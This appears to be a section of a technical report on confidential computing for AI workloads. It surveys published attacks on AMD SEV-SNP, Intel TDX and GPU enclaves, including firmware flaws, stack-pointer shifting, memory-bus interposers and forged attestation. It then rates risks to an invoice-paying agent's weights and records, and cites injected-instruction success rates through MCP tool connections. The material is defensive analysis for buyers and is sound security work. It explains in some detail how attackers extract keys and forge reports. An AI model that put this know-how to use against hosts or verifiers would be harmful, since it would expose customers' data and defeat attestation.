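*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) found that the barriers left a gap through which the hypervisor could write to the table. According to the paper's project page, overwriting just 8 bytes compromises the entire table. The attack worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and did not require control of the firmware. The researchers forged reports, turned on debugging, injected their own code into a virtual machine and restored old contents of its registers, the processor's working storage. The Hacker News (2025)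 reports a success rate of 100%.

Two later attacks redirect the security processor's requests in other ways. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) moved the addresses of devices inside the processor, such as the unit that manages power, and made the security processor write values the attacker had chosen. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control. The device can return values that pass the start-up checks while the protections in real memory remain uninitialised. The host can then read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge its reports, as in Fabricked. Fixing one route therefore didn't secure the start-up process, and a company should expect more attacks of this kind.

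### Changing what a program does without reading its memory

Many server processors run two threads on each core, and a cloud provider may give one thread to a customer's virtual machine and use the other itself. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) exploited this arrangement. A running program keeps temporary values and the addresses it should return to in an area of memory called the stack, and the processor tracks the current position with a stack pointer. AMD's processors have an undocumented setting that turns off a shortcut for updating this pointer. By flipping the setting from its own thread at the right moment, the host could shift the virtual machine's stack pointer by an amount of its choice, up to 640 bytes.

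The program then reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues used this to recover a private signing key, log in through OpenSSH without the password, gain administrator rights, and run their own code in the operating system's kernel. The host never had to read protected memory, so encryption didn't prevent the attack. A host that can log in as the administrator can change the invoice agent's supplier records and payment rules without changing the launch measurement.

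The underlying fault appeared on all eight processors tested, from the first Zen generation to Zen 5. Two of the eight were server chips that support SEV, and the attack worked on both. The attacker must control the hypervisor, and the processor must run two threads per core. Turning off the second thread stops the attack but slows the processor somewhat. AMD has also released a fix in microcode, the processor's updatable internal code. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated the flaw low in severity and had patches for its server chips in July 2025, six months before the disclosure.

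An attack that bypasses a password can still get a low severity score, because these scores fall when an attack needs administrator rights. That makes sense for ordinary software, but the administrator is the expected attacker of a confidential virtual machine, so the score understates the risk that the customer is paying to avoid. Fabricked and RMPocalypse each scored only 5.9 out of 10, although they break SEV-SNP almost completely.

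An earlier attack, CacheWarp, made a virtual machine continue with old values by discarding recent writes before they left the processor's cache. This matters for the rollback defences on stored memory because they assume that a running agent's copy of the newest root is current. Zhang and colleagues report that microcode fixed CacheWarp on Zen 3 and that Zen 4 processors are no longer vulnerable.

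### The review of Intel TDX

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 review by Google and Intel of version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module. The reviewers had the source code, a test machine and help from Intel's engineers, and they found five vulnerabilities. One let a host take over a confidential virtual machine completely, and the other four could leak the module's own memory. An earlier Google review of version 1.0 found ten vulnerabilities before the product shipped (Google Project Zero, 2023).

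The serious flaw, CVE-2025-30513, was in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The new server's TDX module imports the machine's settings in several steps, and the host can interrupt the import between them. During a pause, the host could issue a command meant for creating new virtual machines. That command turned on debugging before checking its other inputs, and left it on when a later check failed. The import then resumed without rechecking the settings.

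The host could now read the key that protects the migration and use it to read the virtual machine's memory. It didn't need a second server, because one host could act as both source and destination, start a migration, and never finish it. The customer would have completed attestation before any of this happened.

Intel fixed the flaw by making the module reject the second command once an import has started. Virtual machines that don't allow migration were never vulnerable, and the attestation report shows whether a machine allows it. Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check that migration is off until the fix is fully deployed, and to keep reviewing the migration policy afterwards, since a careless policy could let a virtual machine move to a server with old firmware. The invoice agent can restart on a new server from its protected store, so the company loses little by keeping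 migration off permanently.

One of the four smaller flaws exposed up to 8 KB of the module's working memory, which would help an attacker prepare a further attack. The other three relied on speculative execution, in which a processor executes instructions before it knows whether they are needed and leaves traces in its cache. One of these could potentially let an attacker recover the module's memory one bit at a time.

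New features accounted for much of the risk. Migration and support for nested virtual machines added 34,862 lines of code to the module, and every customer has to trust that code, even those who use neither feature. The review didn't cover Intel's code for checking the platform's configuration at start-up, which was unavailable, or leaks through memory access patterns, which were out of scope. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced several more flaws in TDX firmware, which could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google said it had already updated its servers.

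### How much anyone has examined NVIDIA's side

A break in the processor's protection probably exposes the GPU's data too, even if the GPU's own protection is intact. A host that can read the virtual machine's memory could take the NVIDIA driver's keys and decrypt the weights on their way to the GPU, and one that can write to that memory could alter the weights before the virtual machine sends them.

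Few reviews of that fence have been published, and Gu and colleagues had less to work with than Google's team, which read the source code of Intel's module. They had to infer much of the GPU's design from outside, without access to the closed CUDA software or a full description of the registers the host could still reach. The Fabricked researchers looked at Intel first, but the check on the chip's internal routing was proprietary and undocumented, so they turned to AMD, which publishes some of its firmware code. AMD's list of broken protections is therefore long partly because outsiders can study its chips. The shorter lists for Intel's start-up checks and NVIDIA's GPUs are weak evidence that those are safer.

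### Leaks that remain when nothing is broken

Even when every check works, the host can observe the encrypted data, the timing of the work and which pages of memory a program accesses. SEV-SNP encrypts the same data at the same address identically each time, so a host that can see the encrypted memory can tell when a value repeats. If the invoice agent always wrote its verdict to the same 16-byte block, and nothing else in that block changed, "pay" would always produce one pattern and "hold" another. The host couldn't decrypt either, but it could soon work out which was which by watching when payments went out.

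Schlüter and colleagues cite two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used the host's view of encrypted memory to recover a neural network's weights and its users' inputs. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) went further by having the hypervisor move encrypted pages around in memory to mount a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the attacker gets data of its choice encrypted and compares the results. Newer AMD processors can hide encrypted memory from the host, so a customer should ask whether the provider has turned this feature on.

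When a language model runs on CPUs instead of a GPU, its memory access patterns could reveal text to the host. The model first looks up each token in a table with one row per token. In Llama 3.1 70B, a row has 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB at 16 bits, which fills four 4 KB pages. The hypervisor manages the virtual machine's memory and can find out which pages it uses, so in principle it could reconstruct an invoice token by token from the sequence of lookups. The simplest way to hide the lookups would be to read the whole table every time, about 2.1 GB per token. On the company's H200, the lookups happen in GPU memory, where the host can't see them, but the tokenizer still runs on the CPU and has its own tables.

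The host also carries the agent's network traffic. If the agent sends its answer one token at a time, the size of each encrypted message reveals the token's length. The invoice agent can easily avoid this by sending complete answers in messages of a fixed size.

Zhang and colleagues note that chip makers haven't closed the leaks through encrypted memory, caches and competition for shared hardware, and leave the software inside the virtual machine to defend against them. Ordinary model-serving software is unlikely to do so. A company running a secret model on an AMD processor should take these leaks seriously, while one running an open model mainly needs to worry about its prompts and records.

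Some leaks come from faults that a vendor can fix. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. To save time, the processor uses a short hash of an item's address to predict where the item is in the cache, but two addresses can share a hash. A malicious host picks an address with the same hash as one the virtual machine used and obtains some of the virtual machine's data before the processor detects that the addresses differ.

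### Demanding a patch level

Most of these flaws have fixes, but the host decides when to install them and can put old firmware back. The customer's defence is to release keys only if the patch level is recent enough. A host using Fabricked can fake the measurement, but it shouldn't be able to claim a patch it lacks, because AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version. AMD's bulletin gives the minimum SEV-SNP firmware version that a verifier should accept, which is 0x5 for the EPYC 9005 series and 0x1C for the 8004 and 9004 series. The 7003 series needs 0x1D and a further bit showing that the fix is active.

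The minimum firmware version has to rise with each new flaw. Fixes for RMPocalypse and Fabricked arrived in different releases, so a server updated to fix RMPocalypse could still be vulnerable to Fabricked.

| Flaw | What the host must control | What the customer loses | Fix released | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Hypervisor | Secrecy, integrity, reliable reports | By October 2025 | 14 October 2025 |
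| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with two threads per core | Integrity, and through it keys and logins | July 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| TDX migration flaw | Hypervisor, if the virtual machine allows migration | Secrecy and integrity | September–December 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Secrecy, integrity, reliable reports | November–December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
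| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Secrecy | Microcode in August 2026; platform firmware planned for November | 2026 |
| Mior | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Secrecy, integrity, reliable reports | Security firmware in August 2026; platform firmware planned for December | 2026 |

The Hacker News (2026) reports the dates for Skyfall and Mior and says customers have to get the platform update from their server's maker. The attacks on both flaws are public, but part of the fix is still months away.

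The researchers told AMD about RMPocalypse, Fabricked and StackWarp eight to ten months before publication. Secrecy gives providers time to update, but Schlüter and colleagues point out that the providers who must be told first may be the attackers. Customers, meanwhile, don't know that an old version is dangerous. Intel had been distributing fixes for its TDX modules since September, but it planned to start the process that lets verifiers recognise outdated modules only after the February disclosure. In the meantime, a verifier that relied on Intel's status service probably had no reason to reject the vulnerable versions.

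The invoice company can shorten this window by requiring the newest available version within, say, two weeks of release, whether or not the vendor has explained what it fixes. If the provider takes longer to update, the agent won't be able to restart, but for a payment agent a few days of manual work are probably better than running on an outdated version. The company can use a checking service run by Intel or Google, but if it also rents its servers from Google, choosing Google's service would mean that Google checks its own servers.

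Patch checks fail if an attacker obtains the signing secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the attestation key from AMD's EPYC 7003 processors. An attacker with that seed could presumably compute the key for a fully patched version and sign a report claiming that version, even on a machine with old firmware. Raising the minimum version wouldn't help, so the company would have to reject the affected chips. Until AMD identifies them, the cautious choice is to refuse the 7003 series.

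Rejecting old firmware also doesn't protect secrets that a vulnerable machine has already received. After a serious flaw, the company should change the bank login, re-encrypt the supplier records under a new key, and check recent payments against its own paperwork.

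## How physical access has broken the protection

Up-to-date firmware stops many attacks by a host's software but does little against someone who can open the server. Protected data travels from the processor to the memory modules, and an attacker can record this traffic or interfere with it by fitting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its socket.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of people who can get physical access to the hardware: technicians and contractors with access to the racks, anyone who handles the hardware in transit, and authorities who compel a data centre to cooperate. The company that owns the building can also get access. The attacks below also require control of the host's software. A hostile operator already has this control as well as physical access, but a dishonest technician would need an accomplice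 with administrator rights.

A thief who steals a server loses the data in its memory when the power goes off. But the processor keeps its signing key, which may be worth more than the data.

### How repeated ciphertext gives away a key

Intel's server processors, like AMD's, encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext every time. Newer AMD chips can hide the ciphertext from the host, but an interposer can still read it from the wires.

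An observer who learns which ciphertext stands for which value at one address can build a dictionary and use it to identify later values at that address. This works only if there are few possible values, so no dictionary could cover a random 128-bit key. But programs often handle a secret in small pieces, each with few possible values.

Signing a report is an example. The signing software picks a secret one-time number, k, and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it works through k a few bits at a time, using a table with one entry for each possible piece. With 4-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. An observer who can match each lookup to one of the 16 entries learns all of k. The published signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

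s = (h + r × d) / k

h is the hash of the report and d is the private key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a known number. Anyone can see h, r and s, so whoever learns k can work out d:

d = (s × k − h) / r

One signature is enough. The usual defence against such leaks, writing the signing code so that it always takes the same time, doesn't prevent this one.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this weakness in two attacks that observe memory traffic without altering the data. For WireTap (2025), they built a DDR4 memory interposer from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, slowed the memory traffic, and extracted an SGX machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek.

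Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Theirs cost under $1,000 and needed only tweezers, a simple soldering iron and an outdated logic analyser, which records digital signals. Their set-up could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for SGX and TDX. They therefore changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on the monitored module, and forced the processor to send that data to memory instead of keeping it in its cache.

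Reports from both SGX and TDX depend on a small Intel enclave that certifies the key used to sign them. Chuang and colleagues extracted that enclave's certified key from a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's status service rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on a machine with no protection.

On AMD, the attack recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding. This result is narrower than the one on Intel because it exposes keys that the customer's software uses, not AMD's attestation key. An attacker could still use it to steal a TLS key or the key that the invoice agent uses to sign its records.

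Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected DDR5 platforms, and maintains the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, so processors already in service will probably remain exposed.

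### What one leaked signing key does

An attacker with a leaked key can forge a report containing any measurement, any challenge and any patch level the key is certified for, so the report passes the checks for approved software and recent firmware.

Adding evidence from a GPU doesn't fix this. Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged programs under TDX, and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one of them a chat interface for language models, accepted the combined CPU and GPU evidence while the workloads ran without any protection.

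The processor's report normally covers the session with its GPU, but an attacker who has the processor's key can forge that part too. NVIDIA's signature then proves only that some GPU is in confidential mode, and the attacker can rent one that is.

In the invoice example, the broker would send the weights key and the bank login to a program on the attacker's own computer, even if the real server were working perfectly.

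When machines share a secret, breaking into one can expose the others. Secret Network, a blockchain system, stores the same master key in the enclaves of all its validators, the computers that check its transactions. Chuang and colleagues read one node's private key directly from its enclave, without using the leaked Intel key, and obtained the master key for the whole network. A company with several servers should therefore give each its own credentials.

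### How revocation works, and why it is weak here

To withdraw a leaked key, the chip maker publishes a signed list of revoked certificates. The verifier rejects any report that depends on a certificate in the list. The list expires, and a verifier should refuse to release keys if it can't get a current copy.

The chip maker has to know which key leaked. Researchers tell the maker, but a thief won't, and forged reports look exactly like genuine ones. A leaked key can make one chip appear to be in two places, so the broker should record which chip each request names and raise an alarm if requests naming the same chip arrive from different networks or overlap in time.

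For an ordinary flaw, the maker issues a fix, machines that install it receive new keys, and verifiers stop accepting the old ones. This doesn't work against an interposer, because an attacker can extract the new key the same way as the old one, and there is no fixed version for verifiers to require. The maker could revoke a whole generation of processors, but this would lock out every honest customer using them.

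Revoking a leaked key also casts doubt on the chip's earlier reports. If the company has kept those reports as signed evidence that approved weights produced each payment, an auditor can't tell after the leak which ones came from the chip, unless an outside party recorded them when they arrived.

### Old data served as new

WireTap and TEE.fail read memory traffic without changing it. Three other attacks change what the processor finds in memory. All three work because server processors no longer guarantee freshness, meaning that a read returns the most recently written data. That guarantee was dropped so that larger amounts of memory could be protected.

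BadRAM (2024), the first of these attacks, altered the small chip on a memory module that tells the processor how large the module is. The chip then reported a larger size than the real one, so two addresses led to the same physical location. This let the host reach protected memory through an address it was allowed to write to. The host couldn't produce new ciphertext without the key, but it could save old ciphertext and put it back later, including the encrypted page that holds a virtual machine's measurement. According to SecurityWeek, the equipment cost $10. AMD responded with firmware that checks for such duplicate addresses when the server starts.

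Battering RAM (2025), from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, got past that check with a $50 interposer for DDR4 memory that behaves normally while the server starts and creates the duplicate addresses only afterwards. On Intel, it gave the attackers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory, and on AMD it revived the attack that the new firmware was supposed to stop. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a defence would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption.

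DDR5 memory receives commands in a different format, which made these address tricks impractical. DDRop, which researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, causes the memory to discard writes instead. DDR5 modules check each command for transmission errors, discard a faulty one and alert the processor. The interposer causes an error in a chosen write command and suppresses the alert, so the old data stays in memory and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

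De Meulemeester and colleagues list parts costing $159 for each interposer, not counting design and assembly. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker needs physical access only once, to install it, and does everything else in software.

DDRop's strongest results are on TDX, which encrypts each virtual machine's page tables and lets only Intel's module edit them. The module clears a new table by filling it with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker had left there, and the attacker's own virtual machine can reach any physical address in the server. This step works every time. Fabricked did something similar to AMD's ownership table by misrouting the writes.

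The researchers used this access in two ways. In the first, they corrupted the settings of somebody else's virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on the machine's debug mode, which let the host copy its memory in plain text and then restore the original settings. The victim's attestation status never changed. In the second, they launched their own virtual machine with a back door and overwrote its launch measurement with that of an approved workload. Intel's module then signed a report for the rogue machine.

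In the second case, no key leaks, so there is nothing to revoke. The report comes from a real, up-to-date Intel processor, which may even be one the invoice company rents.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, although AMD's design also lacks a freshness check. The article also reports that Intel and AMD acknowledged the findings and called them outside their threat models, and that no simple software patch is possible. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the board designs and firmware, so an attacker doesn't have to repeat the engineering.

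| Attack | Parts | Memory | Processors | What the customer loses | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | AMD with SEV-SNP | Integrity, reliable reports | AMD added a check at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy and integrity on Intel; integrity and reliable reports on AMD | Out of scope |
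| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon | Secrecy, including the attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Secrecy; on Intel, reliable reports too | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Intel TDX and server SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Integrity; on TDX, secrecy and reliable reports too | Out of scope |

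### A dropped write and the agent's records

DDRop also weakens a defence that protects the stored records. A running agent can detect an old copy of the disk because it keeps the newest root of its hash tree in protected memory. Suppose the agent records that a supplier's account is revoked, but the attacker drops the write that updates the root and restores the old disk. The old root then matches the old disk, so the agent does not detect the replacement.

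This follows from how the attack works, but the researchers didn't measure it on an agent. The attacker would have to pick out one write among many, and the new root might stay in the processor's cache for a while. But the host controls what else runs on the machine and can push data out of the cache. To protect itself, the company could have the payment gate in its office ask the broker for the current version number before each payment and refuse any payment that relies on an older one.

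### Inside the GPU's package

None of these attacks reaches the working copy of the weights on the company's H200, because the memory inside the GPU's package has no socket for an interposer. Physical access therefore endangers that copy much less than it endangers data in ordinary memory modules.

However, the attacker has easier ways to get the same weights. A host that uses DDRop to switch on debug mode can copy the weights from the virtual machine's memory before they reach the GPU, or take the driver's keys for the link. An attacker who can forge a report doesn't need the server's GPU, because the broker sends the weights key directly to the attacker's program.

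Voltage glitching attacks the GPU chip itself. The attacker disturbs the chip's power supply for a tiny fraction of a second, hoping that it skips an instruction or misreads a value. The obvious targets are settings that the manufacturer fixes permanently by blowing fuses in the chip, such as whether debugging is allowed and which key must have signed the firmware. A glitch doesn't change the fuses, but it can disrupt the code that reads them or acts on them. In 2021, researchers in Berlin used a glitch to take control of the security processor in AMD's server chips and extract the secrets used to derive its attestation keys.

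A comparable result on a GPU such as the A100 would show that a fused setting is only as reliable as the circuit that reads it. It wouldn't show that the H200's confidential mode is broken, because that mode arrived with the generation after the A100, and its start-up code and attestation keys would need a separate test. An attacker also needs the board on a bench and usually many attempts, which is realistic for a stolen or second-hand card but hard to do unnoticed in a working data centre. The lasting danger would be a leaked GPU attestation key, which would let an attacker forge GPU evidence as TEE.fail forged Intel's.

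### The dispute over physical attackers

Intel says that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It disclosed this limit in a 2021 paper, so it didn't plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD points to a table in its SEV-SNP technical paper that lists such attacks as outside the technology's protection.

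The researchers reply that the excluded attacker is the one customers are paying to keep out. KU Leuven's announcement of Battering RAM describes SGX and SEV as technologies meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) likewise explains that an enclave can hide its computations from a provider such as Microsoft Azure. Because the provider owns the racks and employs the technicians who open them, protection that works only against its software is much narrower than these descriptions suggest.

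How much this matters depends on who runs the data center. If the invoice company rents from a large cloud provider, enclaves still help a great deal. Without them, anyone who steals an administrator's password can read the supplier records remotely. If the company uses enclaves with current firmware, the attacker also needs physical access to the right server. A large provider would also lose much more by getting caught stealing one customer's bank details than those details are worth.

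Excluding physical attacks matters far more when the operator may be the attacker. Chuang and colleagues note that some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. In BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, they showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. A cheap, little-known GPU host poses a similar risk.

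A customer who runs a builder's secret model on its own premises also has physical access to the server, along with the administrator's password and as much time as it wants. OPAQUE designed the Weight Custody Manifest for this case. The $159 to $1,000 price of the attack hardware is no real obstacle to a determined customer seeking weights worth millions. A contract and the threat of a lawsuit probably protect the builder more than the enclave does.

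### Stronger integrity modes

Intel recommends cryptographic integrity, the stronger setting of its memory encryption, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The setting is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. It does not stop an attacker who only listens to memory traffic, because listening changes nothing in memory.

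The non-default mode, which hashes each virtual machine's data with that machine's own key, stops half of the DDRop attack. The attacker's virtual machine can't alter another machine's memory without detection, but it can still alter its own control data, because that data is hashed with its own key. The invoice agent's debug mode would therefore stay off, but the attacker could still forge a measurement for a rogue virtual machine and ask the broker for the company's keys. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) confirms that the researchers demonstrated the two attacks on a victim's machine only in the default mode.

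The company should still ask for the stronger mode, because it protects the running agent and the broker can make the remaining attack harder.

### Looking for the interposer

Firmware can test for tampering when the server starts, as AMD's does after BadRAM. Battering RAM evades this by tampering only after the check is over. A slow memory bus used to be another warning sign, because the equipment for the listening attacks couldn't keep up with full speed, but DDRop's board can.

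Trusted firmware might catch a dropped write by reading the data back from memory before relying on it. This seems practical for a few critical structures, such as new page tables, but not for every write a virtual machine makes.

Outages may be a cruder but better signal of tampering. Ordinary servers have to be switched off before anyone can remove a memory module, and the agent can't restart without asking the broker for its keys. After an unexplained outage, the company could withhold the keys until the provider says what happened. This wouldn't reveal an interposer that somebody fitted before the company rented the server.

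### Proving where the machine is

If the broker releases keys only to particular chips, an attacker can't obtain them with a key leaked from a hobbyist's server, because that key's certificate names the wrong chip. Chuang and colleagues call this kind of allow-list more restrictive than checking that a machine is in a secure cloud, and report that several blockchain projects are introducing both checks.

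Someone has to establish which chips are in safe places. Intel suggests that owners identify the platform certificates they hold, so that customers can tell who controls a machine. If the data centre adds a signature, as Proof of Cloud proposes, the signature must identify the same chip as the processor's report. Otherwise, an attacker could rent a genuine machine in the data centre, collect its proof of location, and attach it to a forged report from elsewhere, as Chuang and colleagues did with the NVIDIA evidence.

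A company that keeps an allow-list of servers has to remove any that are stolen, or that the provider retires and sells, because those servers keep their keys. If one stays on the list, whoever has it can take as long as they need to extract the key and then pass every check. The provider would have to report each replacement promptly, which a large cloud company may be unwilling to do for a customer renting one machine.

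### Guarded sites and better memory

A server's location only helps if the site is guarded. Locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone make brief unauthorized access harder, and tamper-evident seals help reveal it. An interposer can arrive inside new equipment, so someone also has to inspect the memory modules and sockets on delivery. A company that owns its server can do all this itself, but it then has little need for an enclave to protect it from the operator.

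A lasting fix would require new hardware. Chuang and colleagues call the encryption in server processors a step back from the older SGX on personal computers and say that combining the older guarantees with large memories needs more research.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposed securing the link between the processor and the memory modules, which adds less overhead than a full hash tree. It encrypts the hashes that travel over the link so that an attacker can't reuse recorded ones. The paper also described an attack that tampers with command and address signals to leave stale data in memory, four years before DDRop did this to real servers. The protection requires changes to the memory modules as well as the processors, so the invoice company couldn't add it to a server it rents today.

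## Judging a deployment from end to end

"Hardware-protected" can describe a server that keeps out a dishonest administrator, or one where somebody has merely switched on memory encryption. A buyer can work out which in five steps:

1. Name the attacker. A server that resists a stolen administrator password may not resist a technician with an interposer.
2. List the assets. For the invoice agent, these are the weights, the working context and its cache, the supplier records and their index, and the keys and logins.
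3. Draw the boundary around everything that runs inside the enclave, and mark each place where data crosses it.
4. Ask for evidence at each crossing.
5. Write down what remains, and decide who will deal with it.

The list of assets matters because "confidential inference" can mean protecting the model or protecting the user's data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on designing such services, treats these as separate goals. In one arrangement it covers, the weights stay secret, but the service provider decrypts each request before passing it to the enclave and can therefore read every invoice.

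The boundary may also be smaller than a buyer expects. Some designs save time by putting only part of the model in the enclave. Forough and colleagues cite a 2026 attack that exploited a common shortcut in such designs and recovered the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model in about six minutes. Logs are easy to forget too. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* leaves the customer to decide what the application may log. An enclave doesn't protect invoices that the application copies into an ordinary log file.

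| Crossing | Evidence to ask for | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's code into the enclave | Source code, and a build that others can repeat | A signature from the builder alone |
| Weights from disk | Their hash inside the measured image | An encrypted file |
| Office to enclave | A report tied to that connection | A valid report by itself |
| Processor to GPU | A GPU report tied to the same session | A report from some GPU |
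| Enclave to stored records | Tags, a hash tree, and a version number kept elsewhere | "Encrypted at rest" |
| Agent to tools and other agents | An independent check on each payment | An authenticated connection |

An agent's connection to its tools is the hardest to secure. MCP, a widely used protocol for these connections, has no built-in attestation, so a tool server can claim unverified permissions. Forough and colleagues cite tests of 847 attack scenarios in which injected instructions succeeded 23% to 41% more often through MCP than through equivalent connections without it.

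Published security advice needs the same check. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers companies practical steps for securing AI systems. One page of the guide, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a claim by the digital-asset company Vaultody that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The claim fails against an attacker who can install a $159 interposer, which has defeated current server enclaves. The page also uses "attestation" for documents that record a model's approved use and support its annual review. These may help an auditor, but they aren't reports signed by a processor.

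### The invoice agent in three settings

In the tables below, "prevented" means that the attack fails, "detected" means that it may work but leaves a sign somebody should notice, and "open" means neither. Copying the weights counts as an attack only where they are secret. For agent memory, the ratings cover changes to records, because a changed record can lead an agent to send money to the wrong account.

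All three settings assume a whole GPU in confidential mode, current firmware, and Intel TDX in its stronger configuration. A second machine with another manufacturer's chip recomputes every answer that leads to a transfer of money.

On a rented cloud server, the company runs an open model and keeps the key broker and the records' version number in its office.

| Attacker | Weights | Agent memory |
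|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Prevented: nobody else uses the GPU | Detected: TDX notices flipped bits in main memory |
| The host's administrator | Prevented: can't write to the enclave, and an altered file fails its hash check | Detected: edited records fail their tags, and an old disk has the wrong version number |
| Whoever controls the firmware | Prevented, while the broker demands current firmware | Detected, on the same condition |
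| A person at the machine | Detected: the second machine disagrees | Open: a rogue machine with a forged measurement can get the records' key |
| An insider at the model's builder | Open: altered weights match their hash | Open: an altered model can write false records |
| The chip maker | Detected: the second machine disagrees | Open: could forge any report |

Some of the open entries are more worrying than others. With a large cloud provider, the company could reasonably accept the risk of an attack by someone with physical access to the machine. An administrator is a more likely attacker, and the protection against administrators is good until somebody finds the next flaw in the firmware.

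When the company uses a secret model in the builder's own data centre, the builder also hosts the agent and its records. The administrator, the technician and the insider may all work for the builder, which approves the software that receives the keys.

| Attacker | Weights | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Prevented, if customers can't run code on the GPU | Open: only the serving software keeps customers apart |
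| The host's administrator | Prevented, unless they can also edit the key policy | Detected, if the customer keeps the version number |
| Whoever controls the firmware | Prevented, while the broker demands current firmware | Detected, on the same condition |
| A person at the machine | Open: depends on guards and cameras | Open: the same |
| An insider at the model's builder | Open: can copy or alter weights before encryption | Open, unless a public log lists every software build |
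| The chip maker | Open: could copy the weights | Open: could forge any report |

The condition about the key policy is easy to overlook. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over the builder's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's access policy, and decrypts the weights, all while the enclave works correctly. Moving the key service to the builder's own machine removes this risk, but the builder then has to secure the service and check attestation reports correctly, which can be difficult.

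When the company buys the same secret model and runs it in its own server room, the company and the model's builder each need protection from the other. The company controls the machine that holds the builder's weights, and the builder's software reads the company's records.

| Attacker | Weights | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Prevented: the company shares the server with nobody | Prevented: the same |
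| The host's administrator | Prevented, with current firmware | Detected, if somebody else keeps the version number |
| Whoever controls the firmware | Prevented, while the builder's broker demands current firmware | Detected, on the same condition |
| A person at the machine | Open: the customer owns the machine | Open: depends on the company's own locks |
| An insider at the model's builder | Open: can copy or alter weights before encryption | Open: the builder's software reads and writes the records |
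| The chip maker | Open: could copy the weights | Open: could forge any report |

NVIDIA suggests that the two parties can usually avoid reading each other's source code by agreeing on signed software, measured builds, permitted network paths, logging rules and a key-release policy. It adds that an independent audit or a source review may still be necessary where the code handles customers' data, as the builder's software does here. The company should also block every network path from the virtual machine except those to the broker and the company's own systems, so that the software, if malicious, would have few ways to send the bank details out.

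### What outsiders can check in published systems

Cohere sells language models to businesses, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* explains the technology behind its Model Vault Encrypted service. The service runs the model in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, aiming to keep prompts and answers from the cloud operator. The customer's software checks the attestation before sending anything, then encrypts each request with a public key. The enclave generated the matching private key and never gives it to Cohere, so an attacker who relayed the attestation report would gain little without that key.

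Cohere acknowledges that side channels and physical attacks remain. It also writes that the hardware can detect memory tampering, and names TDX and SEV-SNP as examples of processors it might use. SEV-SNP keeps no hash of memory, so a customer should ask which processor runs the vault and, if it is TDX, which setting it uses. Intel's attestation service judges the evidence, so Intel would be checking its own chips on a TDX server.

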